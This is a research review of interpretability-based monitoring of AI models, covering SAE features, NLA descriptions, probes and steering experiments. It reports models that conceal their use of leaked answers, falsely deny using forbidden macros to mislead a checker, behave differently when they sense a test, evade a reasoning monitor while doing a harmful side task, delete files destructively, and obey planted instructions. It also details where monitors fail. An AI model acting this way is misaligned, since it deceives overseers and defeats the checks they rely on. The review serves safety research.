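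In another episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had found the answer by accident, although a feature can also be inactive for reasons unrelated to innocence. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then used the answer without disclosing its source.

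The change within one transcript makes the accident plausible. But the absence of active features is weaker evidence than their presence, because an SAE may lack the relevant feature. In a different case, Anthropic found that NLA descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. It suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

### A warning feature that leads to refusal

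Strengthening a feature for dangerous actions can make a model take fewer of them, which suggests that the feature doesn't represent an urge to act dangerously. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which an early version of the model had searched for login credentials that it was not supposed to have. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening the feature made the model search less, and often made it stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model didn't consider it and tried to finish the task by ordinary means.

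In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one brought on refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the action and a sense that it is bad. A simple model shows how these could combine. Let c be the chance that the agent considers the action and r the chance that it refuses after considering it, so that

Pr(action) = c(1 − r).

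When the feature is weak, c might be 0.2 and r 0.1, which gives 18%. At moderate strength, a c of 0.6 and an r of 0.3 would give 42%. At high strength, with both at 0.9, the result would be 9%. A monitor that flagged only the highest scores would then flag mostly refusals.

Steering adds the feature at every token, which may not resemble how it varies naturally, so these results don't show that high natural scores usually precede refusals. In the original transcript, the model went ahead even though the feature was strong. Anthropic's explanation also rests partly on the feature's closest matches among its emotion directions, which were hatred, disgust and rage. The cosine similarities were only about 0.13, so most of the feature has nothing to do with these emotions. But the experiment does rule out the simple reading that a higher score always means the agent is more inclined to act.

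Steering along emotion directions also had an unexpected effect on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism made them less common. The negative and careful directions also made the model more likely to write out its thoughts before acting, which tended to bring up the risks. This probably explains why it took fewer destructive actions.

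The same pattern appeared without steering. The turns before destructive actions showed stronger signs of positive emotion and weaker signs of care than those in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. A monitor that looked for malice or distress would therefore be poorly suited to detecting these incidents, in which the model seems to have acted without much thought. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

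### Knowing about a test without mentioning it

A model may behave better when it represents its situation as a test, and developers would then overestimate how well it behaves in use. Reading the transcript catches this only if the model mentions the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in settings that looked like tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave differently, these figures are little evidence of how common the difference is, but they show that a model's behaviour can depend on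 a test it never mentions in its reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description of the activation at each token, and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. On ten of the 16 evaluations they examined, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

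These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, reading 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and reading 500 would flag about 39%. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

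Nobody can observe that belief directly, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered away. It also fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to look more realistic, though several of these differences were small enough to be noise. In one rewrite, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

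Rewriting is the most convincing check because it keeps the task the same and changes mainly how artificial it looks. The comparison with ordinary use is less convincing because evaluations and coding sessions also differ in subject and style. Steering is less convincing because it adds information about tests to the activations, so the output of an NLA that reads them should mention tests whether or not the steering direction amounts to a belief.

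The measure also misses cases. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure detected suspicion of a test less often than the model wrote that it might be in one. The 50 tokens rarely fell on the part of a long response where the model wrote this, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted turns instead of transcripts. It first removed simulated scenarios that referred openly to evaluation or monitoring. In the remaining scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions (roughly 0.3%) showed this awareness. Anthropic cautions that the real rate could be higher in conversations with more at stake, and few of the coding sessions resembled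 those.

Anthropic also built a difference-of-means probe for awareness of being tested. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA judgements, so at least one of the two methods must be a poor measure of the concept. Both methods flagged the examples in the system card, which makes each example more credible but doesn't show which method to trust in other cases.

Suppressing directions related to awareness of being tested in an early version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. Most of the increase was in cooperation with harmful requests. Deception, self-preservation and attempts to gain power changed little. Steering with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or none. The model therefore seems to behave well in tests partly because it represents them as tests.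 But a direction for suspecting a test may overlap with one for suspecting the user, and suppressing suspicion of the user could also make a model more willing to help with misuse.

Being aware of a test differs from trying to fool its grader. In one training episode, the task forbade macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and added an unused line to its work stating that it hadn't. NLA descriptions referred to misleading a checker, though the model wrote no reasoning about one. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote.

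Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test in a much simpler setting. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an NLA description of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. Steering the model along the difference between the two activations made odd answers much more common, more so than steering in a random direction. The unmentioned information about the reward therefore influenced the answer in this case, although the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

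### Reading an action before it happens

Predicting an agent's next step is the most practical goal for a monitor, because an alarm that comes before an action can prevent it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a reasoning model had written any of its reasoning, linear probes could predict whether it would call a tool. Steering the model with directions taken from the same point changed some of these decisions but not others. The paper concludes that models encode such decisions before they reason.

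However, the prompt often determines whether the model calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests to write or review something, each with one of two tools. The table gives the share of requests for which the model called the tool.

| Request | Tool for writing a file | Tool for submitting a review |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 100% | 34% |
| Review | 4% | 100% |

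Anyone who saw the request and the tool could predict most of these calls. The paper also found an internal state that forms after the model processes the request and before it favours the token that starts a call. Changing this state redirected the decision, so the early signal plays a causal role. But a probe that reads it may be detecting only that the tool fits the request.

This is a problem for detecting agents that an attacker has hijacked. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has encountered an attack from one that is going to act on it. Suppose 50 of 100 sessions contain a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it in ten of them. A probe that perfectly detects planted instructions separates attacked sessions from clean ones with an AUROC of 1, but it doesn't indicate which attacked sessions will go wrong. Only a fifth of its alarms precede an unsafe action.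 Its AUROC for predicting unsafe actions over all 100 sessions is still 0.78, because it correctly ranks the clean sessions below the rest.

Fomin and colleagues built a direction from two sets of examples. It separated those sets with an AUROC of 1.000, but it didn't respond in any of 342 prepared contexts after which the model acted unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* reproduced the problem, then retrained the same kinds of probe to separate agents that would act on the attack from agents that would not. This recovered a signal, with a score of 0.85 on 240 cases. Asking models for a forecast in words, without examples, did not recover one. Showing that a monitor predicts an action therefore requires positive and negative cases that share the same situation and differ in what the agent goes on to do.

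An early probe can also read the model's internal state before the model has worked out what the action involves. *LatentTriad* (2026) tested how well malicious skills, which are add-on instructions that an agent can load, could be detected. When the model had to infer what an operation would act on, a linear probe at the boundary before the answer was right 53.1% of the time, while the model's written answer, with up to 512 tokens to reach it, was right 94.5% of the time. When the prompt stated this information, the probe's accuracy rose to 89.8%.

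The missing accuracy could be due to the probe, since a more complex one might have found information that a linear one couldn't. The result still suggests that if an agent reasons before it acts, a monitor should take another reading at the end of the reasoning. A monitor that reads only the prompt will probably do worst on actions whose danger takes reasoning to recognize.

### Ordinary mistakes with tools

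Most bad tool calls are mistakes rather than rule-breaking. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of mistake in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each prompt eight or 16 times and used the errors the models made on their own rather than planting any.

Their detectors read individual neurons, which are the units of the small network inside each layer. A neuron's contribution to the model's running sum is

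c = |a| · ‖v‖,

where a is the neuron's activation and v is the list of numbers that it adds to the sum, scaled by a. The researchers ranked the neurons by average contribution, once on failures and once on correct runs, and kept the top 3% of each ranking. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero.

| Mistake | Where the detector reads | AUROC | Neurons needed |
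|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool when none applies | End of the prompt | 0.91 to 1.00 | 2 to 16 |
| Not calling a tool that the task requires | End of the prompt | 0.90 to 1.00 | 1 or 2 |
| Calling the right tool with wrong values | The whole written call | 0.86 to 0.90 | About 128 |

The detectors need very little compute because they use so few neurons, but this doesn't mean that the models have special neurons for misusing tools. When the researchers replaced the selected 3% with random neurons from the same layers, AUROC fell by at most 0.011. The information is evidently spread over so many neurons that almost any sample of several thousand contains it. Changing the neurons the detector uses also had no clearer effect on behaviour than changing others.

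Ke and colleagues used separate steering directions to correct the mistakes, computing them from the average difference between correct and failed runs. Steering every prompt away from unnecessary calls also discouraged necessary ones, so they steered only when a detector predicted a mistake. Averaged over the six models, the rate of unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on prompts where no tool applied, and the rate of correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1% on prompts that required a tool.

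These results are good for reliability, and they are the clearest case in which predicting an action is useful without any claim about what the model plans or recognizes. But the detectors were trained on accidental errors, and Ke and colleagues didn't test whether they would respond to an agent that called the wrong tool on purpose. When the models reasoned first, the best place to read moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, as the LatentTriad result suggests it would. Wrong values could be detected only after the model had written the call, when a program could also check them in the text.

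### What activations add to the transcript

An operator who can already read an agent's transcript needs to know what a probe would add. In four settings, Gao compared a monitor that used only the visible text, one that used only activations, and one that combined them. The table gives recall at a threshold set in advance to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, both | Recall, text | Recall, activations | Recall, both |
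|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high in stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped considerably in the first two settings, neither of which involves an agent. In the third, the text monitor and the activation monitor each caught two of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and the combined monitor caught one. At a looser threshold, the text monitor and the combined monitor flagged the same ones of these cases. The fourth setting had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate, and the small gain in AUROC could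 be due to chance.

The quality of the text monitor explains some of this pattern. For high-stakes messages, the monitor used only words and phrases. In the other settings, it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and activations helped less or not at all. A better monitor of the same text could in principle match the probe, so the gains in the first two rows show only that the probe beat these particular text monitors.

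A monitor that reads the agent's features before it acts can at best estimate how likely the agent is to obey a planted instruction, because whether it obeys is partly a matter of chance. Gao ran each of 82 cases with a planted instruction ten times, and in 31 of them the agent obeyed on some attempts but not others. Both agent experiments used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about larger agents or better probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes scored slightly higher than text monitors on agents with secret side tasks, but their text monitors saw only the agents' actions.

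In some of the Mythos Preview episodes, the transcript alone was incriminating. For example, when the model used the answer it had seen by accident, it wrote that its reported margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader could also see that the model's statement about macros was false, but only the activations suggested that it was trying to mislead a checker.

Activations can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its grader's biases. Agents with an NLA could find this underlying cause without access to the model's training data. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and SAEs didn't reliably help. But agents that could search the right part of the training data did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

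In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wrote in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that interpretability methods might one day replace reading the chain of thought but did not yet match it. The main argument for investing in them anyway is that the chain of thought may become less informative. Anthropic saw signs of this in a test that told models to complete a harmful side task without being noticed by a monitor that read their reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 4 to 5% of attempts, compared with 0 to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When given plenty of room to think, the older model usually revealed the side task in its written reasoning, while the newer one wrote only about the main task.

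*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was representing when it acted. The team now concentrates on monitoring misconduct that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

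These reasons rest more on the expected decline of text monitoring than on any proven advantage of probes. That decline would also make probes harder to test. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to decide which of their models' statements were lies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to choose clear cases. If models write down less of what they represent, researchers will have fewer examples of known intent for training a monitor and fewer ways to check whether its alarms are correct.
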